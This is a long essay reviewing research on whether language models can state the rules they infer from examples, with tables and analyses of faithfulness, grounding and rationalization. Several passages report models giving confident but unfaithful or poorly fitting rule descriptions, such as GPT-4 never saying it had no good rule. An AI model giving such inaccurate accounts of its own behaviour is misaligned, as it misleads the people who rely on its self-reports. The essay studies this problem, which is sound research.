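# Should language models be trained to state the rules they infer from examples?

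## Inferring a rule from examples and putting it into words

A large language model is a program that predicts text. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of writing. Given a few labelled examples and a new case, the model will often label the new case correctly without being told the rule. If asked which rule it used, it will usually answer with a clear English sentence. That sentence may describe what the model did, or it may be a sensible guess that has little to do with what the model did. Developers can train models to state their rules better, but it is far from obvious what benefit that training would bring.

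Carrying out a task and describing it are separate abilities. *Instruction Induction* (Honovich, Shaham and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two prompts. The first contains five casual phrases with formal rewrites ("As soon as you can" becomes "At your earliest convenience") and a sixth phrase for the model to rewrite. The second contains the same five pairs, and the model has to write the instruction that connects them, such as "use more formal language". Similarly, most native English speakers put adjectives in the right order, but few can say what the order is.

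### Four ways a model can come to do something

Learning a task from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning. The model's weights don't change, so it loses what it learned once the examples are no longer in the prompt.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. In its simplest form, developers collect prompts with the responses they want, and training adjusts the model, token by token, to imitate those responses. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A model that has only been pretrained may continue a question about the capital of France with a question about the capital of Germany, because lists of questions are common in its training data. After fine-tuning on questions with answers, it replies that the capital is Paris.

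In reinforcement learning, the learner receives a score and has to find out which actions raise it. Lambert gives the example of a thermostat that can switch a heater on or off and gets a point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. It starts by flipping the switch at random and, after many rounds of trial and error, learns to heat the room when it is cold. For a language model, the "action" is usually an entire response, which is scored as a whole. The score may come from a check against a known answer or from a second model that predicts which responses people prefer.

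Chain of thought is text in which a model works through a problem step by step before it answers. Early users got it by adding a line such as "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. The written steps are output like any other, and Li (2024), in *Introspective Interpretability*, cites many studies in which they did not reliably match how the model reached its decision.

Imitation trains a model to produce text like the examples, and reinforcement learning trains it to do well on whatever the scorer measures. Neither uses information about why the model gave a particular answer unless someone adds it.

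### Four examples and three rules that fit them

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, built a collection of tasks in which each input is a string of five words, labelled True or False according to a hidden rule. In the prompt, they tell the model that the pattern is simple and can be expressed in plain English. The table shows a miniature task in this format, with four labelled strings and two probes, which are new strings without labels, and how three candidate rules would classify all six.

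| Input | Label in the prompt | Contains "lizard" | Contains an animal word | Contains the letter z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river lizard lamp stone ring | True | True | True | True |
| song bread lizard field rain | True | True | True | True |
| gate fire clay shoe bell | False | False | False | False |
| plum coat window salt road | False | False | False | False |
| quiet horse lamp stone ring | none (probe) | False | True | False |
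| frozen lamp stone ring bell | none (probe) | False | False | True |

The three rules give the same labels on the four example strings, so the examples give no reason to prefer one of them. The probes can distinguish them. If a model labels the horse string True and the frozen string False, its labels fit the animal rule. The reverse pattern fits the letter z rule, and two Falses fit the "lizard" rule. Two Trues would rule out all three and suggest another rule, perhaps "contains an animal word or a z".

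Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) ran this design on real text in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. They showed 16 examples, in which two features predicted the label equally well, to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. In one set-up, every review labelled 1 was a positive film review and every review labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review. The models then labelled 1,200 inputs on which the two features disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews. For each candidate rule, the researchers computed the share of the model's labels that matched it. Because there are only two labels and the rules always disagree on these inputs, the two shares add up to one, and a share near one half means that the model has no clear preference.

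Both versions of GPT-3 often showed strong preferences between rules. They used sentiment far more than length, punctuation or the presence of a given word. On tasks with pairs of sentences, the original GPT-3 tended to use surface features such as shared words, while the version that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions tended to use meaning. The examples fit more than one rule, so the model's earlier training determines which one it follows, and that may not be the rule the person who wrote the examples had in mind.

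More examples make it easier to identify the intended rule. Honovich and colleagues note that the single pair "The coffee is too hot" and "The, too, hot" fits both "words containing the letter T" and "words of three letters", and that five pairs were usually enough to identify the rule in their tasks. Sherburn and colleagues found that a person needed at least 16 examples for the harder rules in their own collection. They also found that ordinary examples were not enough to determine a rule exactly. For instance, it takes an input with "DOG" to show whether "contains the word 'dog'" ignores capital letters. They therefore added altered inputs, with changes such as misspellings, synonyms and stray spaces.

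No finite number of examples finishes the job, however. The classic argument comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke, and Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning as Use*, apply it to language models. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Everything this person has done with the word "plus" fits addition. It fits "quus" just as well, where

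x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

In Kripke's example, a person asked for 68 plus 57 says 125. A sceptic asks which fact about the person's earlier sums made 125 the right answer rather than 5. Saying that the person was disposed to add all along doesn't answer the sceptic, because the earlier sums are equally good evidence of a disposition to follow "quus", a rule that matches addition on those sums but gives 5 for this one. Kripke's own solution relies on a community that keeps correcting its members. Barman and colleagues observe that a model under test has no such community, only a fixed list of past judgments.

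The worry is more practical for models than for people, since nobody seriously expects a person to follow quus. Barman and colleagues report that models add with near-perfect accuracy when the numbers are no longer than those in training, but that accuracy collapses beyond that length. "It adds the two numbers" therefore describes the intended task but is a poor guide to what those models do with long numbers.

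### Correct, faithful, grounded

The last example shows that the question "is the stated rule right?" conflates three things that need separate terms: the rule behind the labels, the rule that the model's behaviour follows, and the source of the sentence that the model writes.

A stated rule is *correct* if it is the rule that generated the labels. It is *faithful* if it predicts what the model does, including on new and unusual inputs. It is *grounded* if the same internal process produces both the statement and the model's behaviour.

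Suppose the intended rule behind the four strings was "contains 'lizard'". One model labels strings by whether they contain the letter z, so it labels the frozen string True and the horse string False. When asked for its rule, it answers that the string must contain the word "lizard". This answer is correct, because it matches the intended rule, but unfaithful, because the model doesn't use that rule. A second model labels the horse string True and the frozen string False, and answers that the string must contain an animal word. This answer is incorrect but faithful, so it is a better guide to the second model's next label than the first model's answer is to the first's.

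Sherburn and colleagues would have marked an unexpected rule as correct if it fit the examples, but they found none. In the 200 replies they read from models working in context, and hundreds more from fine-tuned models, the stated rule was either the expected one or one that contradicted the examples in the prompt. They tested GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are several generations old, on simple rules, so the finding is weak evidence of how often models now make faithful but incorrect statements.

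Grounding is harder to see because it concerns where the description came from. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, requires that the description would have changed if the internal state had been different. Many true self-descriptions fail this test. For example, a model may say that it is a transformer (the standard design for language models) because it learned that sentence in training, without inspecting its own architecture.

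Suppose a model in the lizard task labels strings by whether they contain the word "lizard". When asked for its rule, it rereads the four strings, looks for what the True ones share, and replies "lizard". The reply is correct and faithful, but it isn't grounded, because the model would have given the same reply if it had been labelling by the letter z. A reply can also be grounded but wrong. Suppose the process behind the labels responds to reptiles, and the model draws on that process but replies "contains an animal word", which is too broad. The reply is grounded because it would have mentioned letters if the process had responded to letters. But this rule mislabels the horse string, and whoever wrote the labels didn't mean animals.

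A statement is a genuine report if it is both faithful and grounded. A rationalization is a reason constructed to suit the answer or the listener. It can be written in good English and even describe the task correctly.

Much of the older literature uses "faithful" for both properties. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning behind a prediction, and distinguish it from a plausible one, which people find convincing. They warn that human judges can rate only plausibility, because a judge who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any short explanation of a complicated model leaves something out.

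For a stated rule the degree is easy to compute once somebody has chosen the test inputs:

faithfulness = (inputs on which the stated rule and the model agree) ÷ (all inputs tested).

The score depends heavily on the choice of inputs. The model that labels by z but gives "lizard" as its rule scores 4 out of 4 on the original strings and 1 out of 2 on the probes, and it would score zero on a test made up entirely of strings like the frozen one.

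Tests of whether an explanation is faithful can disagree even on a single input. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows this for explanations that pick out the important words. One common test keeps only the chosen words and checks that the model's confidence holds up. Another deletes them and checks that its confidence falls. Suppose a model labels a string True if it contains an animal word, the string is "lizard horse lamp stone ring", and the explanation is the single word "lizard". The explanation passes the first test, because "lizard" alone keeps the label True. It fails the second, because "horse" still makes the label True after "lizard" is deleted. The first test checks whether "lizard" was enough for the label, and the second checks whether it was needed. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful"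 leaves such choices open and that whoever runs the test has to justify them. For stated rules, asking for a rule that specifies which strings count as True avoids this ambiguity.

### Where behaviour runs out

Better test inputs can distinguish the rule "contains 'lizard'" from "contains an animal word", but they can't distinguish every pair of rules. Sherburn and colleagues imagine a model whose rule is "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where "zyrpluk" is a made-up word. Unless a tester happens to type "zyrpluk", this model labels every string as a model that only detects "lizard" would. They consider such a rule unlikely given what models learn in pretraining, which seems reasonable. The same problem arises with more ordinary rules when the range of test inputs is narrow. If "lizard" is the only word in the list with a z in it, the rules "contains 'lizard'" and "contains the letter z"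 give the same label to every available string.

Even an unlimited supply of labeled examples would not distinguish some processes from each other. One process might scan the string for the word "lizard", while another might delete every "lizard" and check whether the string got shorter. These are different computations, but they give the same label for every possible input. Inferring the process from the labels would require what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. They point out that many tests of faithfulness implicitly rely on this assumption, but they do not claim it is true.

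Testing for grounding therefore requires a different kind of evidence. Sherburn and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a model that consults its own processing from one that writes the most likely sentence given the prompt. That sentence may be very good, because pretraining data contain many examples of people explaining themselves. Lindsey notes that models can learn from such examples how to act introspective, whether or not they are. In his own experiments, he alters a model's internal activity to see whether its self-description changes accordingly.

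Training models to state their rules could make the statements more honest or only more fluent. Li hopes that methods that require a model's statements to match its measured behaviour and internal workings will give the model a usable account of itself. But training could instead teach the model only what a good account sounds like. Jacovi and Goldberg saw no guarantee that systems trained on written explanations learn more than this.

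## How well models state the rules they apply, and apply the rules they state

What training can add depends on how well models already describe what they do. An articulation is the rule a model says it is applying, and it can fail in two ways. The model may follow a rule that it can't put into words, as most people do with the order of adjectives. Or it may state a good rule but not follow it when labeling new cases.

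### Following a rule without being able to state it

Showing that a model failed to state its rule first requires good evidence that the model follows that rule. Sherburn and colleagues designed their dataset, ArticulateRules, around this check. It contains 29 rule templates, such as "starts with the word W", "contains a digit" and "does not contain the word W", where W is replaced by a specific word to make a rule. It also uses 15 kinds of edited strings to determine exactly which rule a model follows. For the rule "starts with the word 'bush'", one edit changes "bush field lion river ring" to "shrub field lion river ring", which a model that judges by meaning might still label True. Another edit changes "paris" to "parisian".

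To test models working in context, the researchers gave each model a prompt with 64 labelled strings, half of them edited. The model then labelled new strings, both ordinary and edited. The researchers kept the kind of edit under test out of the prompt, so the model couldn't copy the right treatment from an example. If the model's labels still agree with the rule about 90% of the time or more, the researchers consider it fair to expect the model to state that rule.

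Two tasks tested whether a model could state the rule. In the multiple-choice task, the model picked between two rules, only one of which fit the examples. In the free-form task, it wrote out the rule, and a person or GPT-4 compared its answer with the expected one. The table gives each model's average over the three templates on which it labelled ordinary strings most accurately. Ada, Babbage and Curie are smaller versions of GPT-3.

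| Model | Correct labels, ordinary strings | Correct labels, edited strings | Picked the right rule of two | Wrote the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 96% | 82% | 51% | 0% |
| Babbage | 92% | 73% | 51% | 0% |
| Curie | 94% | 76% | 44% | 1% |
| GPT-3 | 99% | 90% | 45% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 72% |

These scores are dated, since Sherburn and colleagues finished most of the work by June 2023. They are also imprecise. With 32 prompts per template, each articulation score is based on 96 replies, and Curie's 1% is a single correct reply. Curie also mislabelled about a quarter of the edited strings, so the intended rule described its behaviour poorly, and its failure to state that rule is weak evidence that it can't state the rules it applies. GPT-3 shows the clearest gap between applying a rule and stating it. It labelled about 90% of the edited strings correctly, but it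 did no better than chance at picking the rule from two options and wrote the rule correctly in 7 of 96 replies.

GPT-4 got 69 of 96 free-form answers right (72%). OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, unlike the GPT-3 models in the table. Sherburn and colleagues think this may explain part of the improvement, although fine-tuning GPT-3 on correct rules did little for its free-form answers. GPT-4's perfect multiple-choice score means less than its free-form score, because a model may get the right option just by picking the one that most resembles the strings.

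Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, tested GPT-4 on harder rules than "contains the word 'lizard'", taken from an experiment on people. The model was shown small sets of objects such as "medium blue rectangle" and had to work out which of them counted as "wudsy", a made-up word. Of the 112 rules, 34 only combine an object's own features, as in "blue or small, but not both". The other 78 compare the object with the rest of its set, as in "the only blue object". For each rule, GPT-4 worked through 25 sets, about 75 objects in all, and saw the correct labels for each set before moving on to the next.

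In one experiment GPT-4 only labelled objects, and in another it was told to infer the rule, explain it concisely and then label the objects. Loo and colleagues turned the stated rules into Python code to compute the labels each rule implied, then compared these with GPT-4's own labels and the correct ones.

On the 34 simpler rules, 96.3% of GPT-4's labels agreed with the rule it had just stated, but only 15 of its 34 final rules (44.1%) were equivalent to the true one. Some of those 15 were more complicated than necessary. For "circle or blue", GPT-4 wrote "blue or (yellow or green circle)". Some of the other 19 were far off. When the true rule was that an object must be both a circle and blue or else neither, GPT-4's final rule was "green or (triangle)", which fit 53% of the labels it had seen. None of its final rules for the 78 harder cases was equivalent to the true rule, and none compared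 objects with each other.

Loo and colleagues argue that the simplest explanation of the 96.3% is that the stated rules and the labels come from a common representation inside the model. That would be an important finding, but the model states its rule before it labels the objects, which allows a more ordinary explanation. Each token that a language model writes depends on all the text before it, including text the model wrote. Once "green or (triangle)" is in the text, the model can label triangles True by following it as an instruction. A model with no information about how it would otherwise have labelled the objects could reach the same agreement by working out a rule afresh from the visible examples and then following it.

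The accuracy figures are also evidence against the common representation. On the last quarter of the objects for the simpler rules, GPT-4 got 98.7% right when it only labelled and 93.4% right when it had to state a rule first, so its error rate rose about fivefold. For the harder rules, accuracy fell from 73.7% to 68.7%. If GPT-4 had already been using the rule, writing it down shouldn't have lowered its accuracy. The two prompts differed in more than the request for a rule, and each model went through each list only once, so the comparison is imperfect. But it suggests that whatever GPT-4 did when it only labelled was more accurate than the rules it wrote.

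For newer models, Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *HERO'S JOURNEY*, measured both abilities in a text adventure. A warrior has to defeat a guardian, and the right weapon or the right sequence of actions depends on the guardian's class and role. The prompt contains accounts of earlier quests, which are enough to determine the rule, along with four misleading ones that follow no pattern. The score for playing is the success rate multiplied by an efficiency term:

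efficiency = (n/t − 1) ÷ (n − 1),

where n is the number of attempts that trying everything would take and t is the number the model used. Success on the first attempt scores 1 and success on the last possible attempt scores 0. Separately, the model describes the hidden rule, and a second model marks the description as wrong, partly right or right (0, 0.5 or 1 after rescaling). The table shows three of the eight tasks for three of the six models. Seven people provided the comparison.

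| | Weapon rule with an exception: play / state | Two-part weapon rule: play / state | Two-part action rule: play / state |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.83 / 0.42 | 0.93 / 0.60 | 0.12 / 0.07 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 0.60 / 0.00 | 0.45 / 0.47 | 0.00 / 0.03 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.70 / 0.42 | 0.91 / 0.80 | 0.03 / 0.42 |
| People | 0.78 / 1.00 | 0.75 / 0.79 | 0.57 / 0.57 |

Gemini played the task with an exception fairly well without being able to state any part of the rule, but it may have had no rule to state, so this may not be an example of the first gap. In that task the guardian's class determines which of four weapons is needed, except that guardians with one role always require a particular weapon. Half the test cases involve the exception. A player with no rule in mind could buy whatever defeated an earlier guardian of the same class and, if that failed, try the other three weapons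 in random order. This player would get the ordinary cases right at once and average about 0.15 on the exceptional ones, for an overall score of 0.57, close to Gemini's 0.60.

Zheng and colleagues suspect something similar. Across models and tasks, scores for playing and stating correlate only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.54, against 0.85 for people), and on one task the models' success rose and fell with the chance of guessing right by copying a weapon from the examples. They also marked descriptions for correctness rather than faithfulness, so a model that copied and truthfully said so would get zero. They limited replies to 512 tokens, which leaves little room for a chain of thought, and didn't test the largest models of either company. GPT-5.4-mini still resembles GPT-3 in scoring higher for playing than for stating, which it does on all four weapon tasks. The two scores measure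 different things, though, so the size of the difference means little.

### Stating a rule without being able to apply it

The last column of the table also shows the opposite case: GPT-OSS-120B got partial credit for describing the two-part action rule but almost never carried it out. In a separate test of two models, Zheng and colleagues compared naming the right weapon or sequence in a single reply with acting it out over many turns. On the action tasks, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy in the single reply was 0.27 higher than its score for playing. The lower score for playing may be due as much to the length of the games as to difficulty applying the rules.

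Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, isolated the problem more cleanly by giving the same written rules to two different interpreters. GPT-4 proposed rules from a handful of examples. A program applied each rule to the examples, picked the one that got the most right, and sent its failures back to GPT-4 so it could revise the rule. This went on for up to three rounds, and the researchers then tested the final rule on new inputs.

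One of their four datasets asks for translations of commands in a tiny invented language, given 14 examples. GPT-4 wrote grammar rules for the language, and a parser (a program that applies grammars) carried them out. The best version of this method solved 95% of the tasks, counting a task as solved only if every new input was right. When GPT-4 applied the rules itself, the share of tasks solved fell from more than 80% to almost zero. Performance also fell on the other three datasets, though by less.

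The scoring exaggerates the collapse somewhat, because one wrong output fails the whole task. If each task had ten inputs, a model that got 80% of individual inputs right would solve only about one task in nine. Applying a formal grammar by hand is also difficult, because one rule's output feeds into another, sometimes several levels deep. Qiu and colleagues say they wouldn't expect a language model to match a parser at this. Still, GPT-4 was given the rule in a form it had chosen, and its outputs didn't follow from it, so anyone using the rule to predict those outputs would have been badly misled.

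*An Incomplete Loop*, by Liu, Neubig and Andreas (2024), separates three abilities: learning from examples, stating the rule behind them (the instruction induction task of Honovich and colleagues) and following a supplied rule. Their simplest task uses linear functions. Given pairs such as (−10, −213), (9, 167) and (4, 67), the model must find the output for 15, which is 287 because the function is 20x − 13. Two pairs are enough to determine the line, and the models were given five. GPT-4-turbo answered correctly 30% of the time from the examples alone and 96% of the time when the prompt included the formula.

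GPT-4-turbo could follow linear functions very well, while GPT-4 could barely follow its own grammars, probably because grammars take more work to apply. A linear function takes one multiplication and one addition, while a grammar takes a long chain of steps that must all be correct. How well a model applies the rules it states therefore depends on the task, and following a stated rule on an easy task is poor evidence that the model will do so on a hard one.

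Liu and colleagues also had models write five candidate rules, choose the best and then use it. On linear functions, and usually on a small invented language of colour words, models did better this way than when they answered straight from the examples. GPT-4-turbo and the smallest Llama model did better on the colour language with their own rules than with the true ones, even though their own were sometimes wrong. How well a model learned from examples was a poor predictor of how well it could state rules, so self-description may not improve along with performance.

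In *StrategyBench* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one model, Qwen3-8B, read three examples of a task and wrote a general strategy for it. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, then applied the strategy to new questions. The table compares this method with answering directly from the examples and with chain of thought, showing the percentage of correct answers in three of the paper's six groups of tasks.

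| Method | Numerical tasks | Logic tasks | Language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer from examples | 34.3 | 11.2 | 4.4 |
| Written strategy | 15.9 | 38.6 | 22.1 |
| Chain of thought | 57.3 | 43.1 | 19.4 |
| Written strategy and chain of thought | 69.6 | 55.3 | 36.1 |

On numerical tasks, a written strategy alone cut accuracy by more than half, but a strategy combined with chain of thought gave the best result. Many of the strategies must therefore have been usable, and the second model mostly lacked the space to carry them out. This is encouraging for the second gap, because chain of thought is easy to add and current models use it routinely. Tan and colleagues can't separate the remaining errors caused by bad strategies from those caused by bad application, and their largest model has only 14 billion weights.

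They also fine-tuned the strategy writer on strategies that had improved performance in earlier runs. On new questions of the kinds it had trained on, the share of its outputs in the required format rose from 7% to 62%, and agreement between repeated answers to the same question rose from 60% to 70%, but correctness fell slightly. A developer who judged the training by reading its outputs would have thought it a success. When they compared two prompts without any training, the prompt that produced more well-formed strategies (57% against 23%) also led to fewer correct answers (17.0% against 20.9%). These strategies are only a loose analogue of self-report, since one model was writing for another.

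### Stating the rule first, then following it

If models describe their behaviour badly, one solution is to make the behaviour follow the description. The model writes a rule before it labels anything, and then the model or something else uses that rule to assign the labels. Because the rule is now part of the labelling process, it no longer has to report a hidden one.

In the strict form of this proposal, the labeller sees the written rule and the new case but not the original examples. The rule is then, almost by definition, faithful except where it is misapplied. It is also grounded, since a different rule would have produced different labels. The parser in the experiment by Qiu and colleagues is close to this ideal. It applies the same rule to every input, so anyone who reads the rule can predict the output. When the test used longer lists of numbers than the examples had, GPT-4's direct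 answers lost more accuracy than the answers computed from its written rules.

Even the strict form leaves some decisions outside the stated rule. For example, "contains the word 'lizard'" leaves open whether "lizards" counts. Anyone can inspect how a parser decides this, but a language model decides it the same way it labels anything else, so part of the original problem remains in borderline cases.

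Many practical versions are looser and keep the examples in view, because the examples contain information that the rule leaves out, and removing them lowers accuracy. In Loo and colleagues' experiment, for example, GPT-4 labelled objects with both its rule and all the earlier examples in view. Its labels agreed with the rule 96.3% of the time, which is high, but the other 3.7% must have come from something other than a correct application of the rule. Agreement would also look the same if GPT-4 had ignored the rule on easy objects and labelled them from the examples, since both methods would usually give the same answer. To find out whether GPT-4 used the rule, a researcher would have to change the rule and see whether the labels change with it.

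Zhu (2026), in *Think Through a Bottleneck*, tested a more elaborate version called hourglass reasoning on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The method divides the work between separate calls to the model that share no conversation. The first call writes a scheme for reading the inputs and some notes. The second derives a transformation rule from the scheme and notes, and the notes are then discarded. The third turns the scheme and the rule into a program or a written plan. The last compares the results on the examples with the correct answers, revises the rule and rewrites the program from scratch.

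On ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers how one coloured grid turns into another, GPT-5.5 scored 60.6% on its first run with the hourglass method and 51.9% with a standard method in which the model writes a program and repeatedly corrects it. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained about as much. The hourglass runs used roughly three times as many tokens on GPT-5.5 and twice as many on Gemini, so part of the gain may come from extra computation.

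In Zhu's variations on the method, separating the stages mattered far more than having the rule in view. When GPT-5.5 wrote the same scheme and rule in one continuous context, its score dropped to 41.5%, well below the standard method. When the revising call saw the program but not the scheme or rule, the score was 58.1%, almost as high as with the full version. Zhu describes the scheme and rule as the only things passed between stages, but each of the four stages also receives the original examples, so the program can follow the examples wherever the rule is vague or wrong. Zhu measured accuracy and didn't check whether the outputs agreed with the written rule.

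This hardly matters for the grid puzzles, because the final product is a program. The program is an exact statement of how it turns one grid into another, regardless of the English rule, and a reader can run it on a new grid to see the result. It doesn't explain how the model came up with the program, but for many purposes nobody needs to know that.

*Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) tested how explaining an answer affects the accuracy of four models that classify images from a few labelled examples. It compared a bare label with four kinds of explanation: a short one in plain English, a list of visual features, a set of if-then rules that the model checks against the image, and axioms in a formal logic. Average accuracy fell steadily across these formats, from 93.8% for the bare label to 90.1% for the axioms.

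The title overstates these results. Models of this kind score almost as well when they give an explanation in plain English. Scores fell by about 0.2 points with plain English and about 1.5 with if-then rules. Each model saw 104 images per condition, so the uncertainty on a single model's score is one or two points, and two of the four models did slightly better with a plain explanation than without one. Most of the drop under formal logic comes from one small model, Qwen3 VL 8B, which fell from 95.1% to 83.0%. The average of the other three fell by less than a point.

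Stating a rule may barely reduce accuracy because the model barely uses the rule. A model that learned to recognise Siamese cats in pretraining can label the picture correctly whatever it writes about the ears. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate what the models learned from the examples from what they already knew, and they report that a model could name the right flower while getting the number of petals wrong. In the experiment by Loo and colleagues, the word "wudsy" had no prior meaning, so the model had to rely more on the stated rule, and stating it lowered accuracy by five points. A small drop in accuracy could therefore mean either that the rule is a good one or that the model isn't using it.

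A more basic limit of state-then-follow is that it replaces a behaviour without explaining it. A bank might want to know why a model turned down last month's loan applications. If the model writes a policy today and follows it from now on, the bank gets a policy it can read but learns nothing about last month's decisions. Nor would a new policy explain habits that a model picked up in training and applies without being asked for a rule. State-then-follow is a good way to build a predictable classifier where the task allows it, but it doesn't test whether a model can report on itself.

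### Patterns that resist wording

Zhu also used 144 puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad, in which the solver gets a few translated phrases from an unfamiliar language and has to translate new ones. The method couldn't use programs for these puzzles, so one call to the model wrote a rule in prose and another applied it. The scores are for the first run.

| Method | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
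|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 58.3% | 64.6% |
| Rule written and revised in one context | 25.0% | 32.6% |
| Hourglass reasoning | 46.5% | 63.1% |

Writing the rule down in the simple way cut both models' scores by half or more. Hourglass reasoning recovered nearly all of the loss for Gemini and about two thirds for GPT-5.5. With five runs to choose from, Gemini did better with hourglass reasoning than with direct answers (79.9% against 68.1%), while GPT-5.5 still did slightly worse. Zhu's explanation is that a rule in prose leaves out small details the model would have used if it had answered directly, and that each revision leaves out more. The results fit that explanation, but they would also fit the possibility that a model answering directly draws on extensive knowledge of how languages work, which it leaves out of a rule written for one puzzle.

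Liu and colleagues found a similar problem with Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text on the web. Having models infer a word list and a sketch of the grammar from example sentences usually did not improve their translations. But most of the models also made poor use of the correct word list and grammar, so the wording of the inferred rules was probably not the main obstacle.

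It is hard to tell in advance which patterns models will struggle to put into words. Textures such as "woven" and "braided" are easier to recognise than to define, yet in tests by Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues, accuracy fell least on textures as explanations became more formal. Between the bare label and the axioms, it fell by 3.2 points on textures, 3.5 on flowers, 3.8 on everyday objects and 4.1 on pets. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues report that textures showed the steepest fall, but these figures come from their own table. Textures were, however, the hardest images to classify at every stage.

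Performance also depends on the language available for stating the rule. On small grid puzzles in 2023, GPT-4 got 33.1% of outputs right when it answered directly, and at most 18.7% when it wrote rules in English and then translated them into code. Qiu and colleagues suggested that some of these puzzles depend more on matching patterns than on rules. Three years later, GPT-5.5 was solving most of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 with written rules and programs, so some of what had seemed impossible to put into words was only too hard for GPT-4 to express.

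In other cases, no short rule will match what the model does. A model that judges whether a review is positive may weigh hundreds of small signals, and no sentence of reasonable length will reproduce its verdicts on mixed reviews. If the developer makes it follow a short rule, it will misjudge some mixed reviews that it used to get right. If the developer leaves the model as it was, the short rule is a summary, and users need to know how often that summary fails. The harder rules of Loo and colleagues show a worse outcome. When the rule was "one of the smallest", GPT-4 answered "large or (medium triangle) or (small (rectangle or triangle))". This answer looks precise, but it strings together features of objects GPT-4 had seen, and it fit 35% of the labels. GPT-4 did not say that it had no good rule.

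People aren't obviously better at stating the rules they apply. In the original experiment, researchers asked human participants to describe their rules. The answers were generally much less specific than the rules the participants seemed to be applying, and the researchers didn't analyse these answers. A vague answer can still be more honest than GPT-4's list, because the speaker doesn't claim precision they lack. Training that rewards a model only for exact rules would discourage it from giving such an answer.

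## Where a stated rule can come from

In the experiment by Loo and colleagues, GPT-4's labels usually agreed with the rule it stated. A model's labels may agree with its stated rule for several reasons, and identifying the right one requires knowing what caused the model to state that rule.

Rationalization is also defined by its cause. The speaker gives a reason because it fits the answer or suits the listener, rather than because it produced the answer. The reason can still be true. Someone who buys a car because a friend has the same one, and later cites its low fuel consumption, may well be right about the fuel consumption.

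### Four routes to a statement

*Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025), a Brown University project, describes several causal graphs for a model that labels an object and states its rule. The table shows the main four, with arrows pointing from cause to effect.

| Route | What causes what |
|---|---|
| Shared representation | examples → internal rule → label, and the same internal rule → statement |
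| Fresh inference | examples → label, and separately examples → statement |
| Justification | examples → label → statement |
| Statement first | examples → statement → label |

Suppose a model is given the four labelled strings from the lizard task, labels "quiet horse lamp stone ring" True, and states its rule as "contains an animal word". With a shared representation, an internal state that stands for animals would have produced both the answer and the wording of the rule. In fresh inference, the model would have reread the four strings when asked for its rule and inferred the animal rule then, whatever had produced its answer. In justification, it would have read its own answer and found something in the horse string that could explain it, though the answer may have come from a habit of answering True. If the statement came first, the model would have written the rule and then applied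 it to the horse string. Real models may mix these routes.

They predict different things when a researcher interferes with the examples, the answer or the model's internal state.

| Route | Edit the examples | Swap the answer before the model explains it | Alter the internal state behind the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared representation | The statement changes only if the labelling does | The statement stays the same | Label and statement change together |
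| Fresh inference | The statement may change while the labelling doesn't | The statement stays the same, unless the model counts its answer as one more example | The label changes but the statement doesn't |
| Justification | The statement changes mainly when the label does | The statement changes to fit the new answer | The statement changes only if the written label does |
| Statement first | The labelling changes only if the statement does | Nothing changes, because the statement is already there | The label changes only by way of the statement |

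The easiest of these tests is to replace the examples with ones that follow another rule, but it is also the least useful, because the label and the statement should both change whichever of the four routes the statement came from. An edit that can change one without the other is more informative. For instance, a researcher could add a string that should make any reader give up "lizard" but doesn't change the model's own labels.

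Fresh inference is the hardest source to rule out while the examples are visible. A second model that had never labelled anything could read the four strings and write "contains 'lizard'", so a correct statement is poor evidence of how the first model made its earlier decision. Fresh inference differs slightly from rationalization because the model is working out which rule fits the examples, not defending its answer.

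### Swapping a model's own answer

The Brown project altered the internal state and the answer in a small Llama 3.1 model from Meta. The task came from Loo and colleagues, but here the model labelled a new object before stating the rule, so it could not have used the stated rule to choose the label.

In one experiment, the researchers disturbed the model's encoding of the example labels until the model gave the opposite answer for the same object. They then used activation patching, copying internal activity between the disturbed run and a normal one, a few tokens and layers at a time. They tested two rules, "not a circle" and "blue or a circle". Some patches flipped the label, but none changed both the label and the stated rule.

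In another experiment, the researchers let the model label the object, replaced its answer with the opposite one and asked for the rule. The stated rule changed about 90% of the time. When they kept the examples but presented a different final object that should get the same label, the stated rule changed about 80% of the time, across five rules with ten sets of examples each.

The project concludes that the model uses one representation to label examples and another, influenced by the written label, to state its rule. The label's influence is plausible, but the 90% figure doesn't show whether the model is justifying the label or inferring a new rule from it. Suppose the rule is "not a circle" and the model correctly labels a circle False. After that label is swapped to True, the prompt contains examples that fit "not a circle" and one label that contradicts it. A reader with no stake in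 the answer would also change the rule if they treated every label as data.

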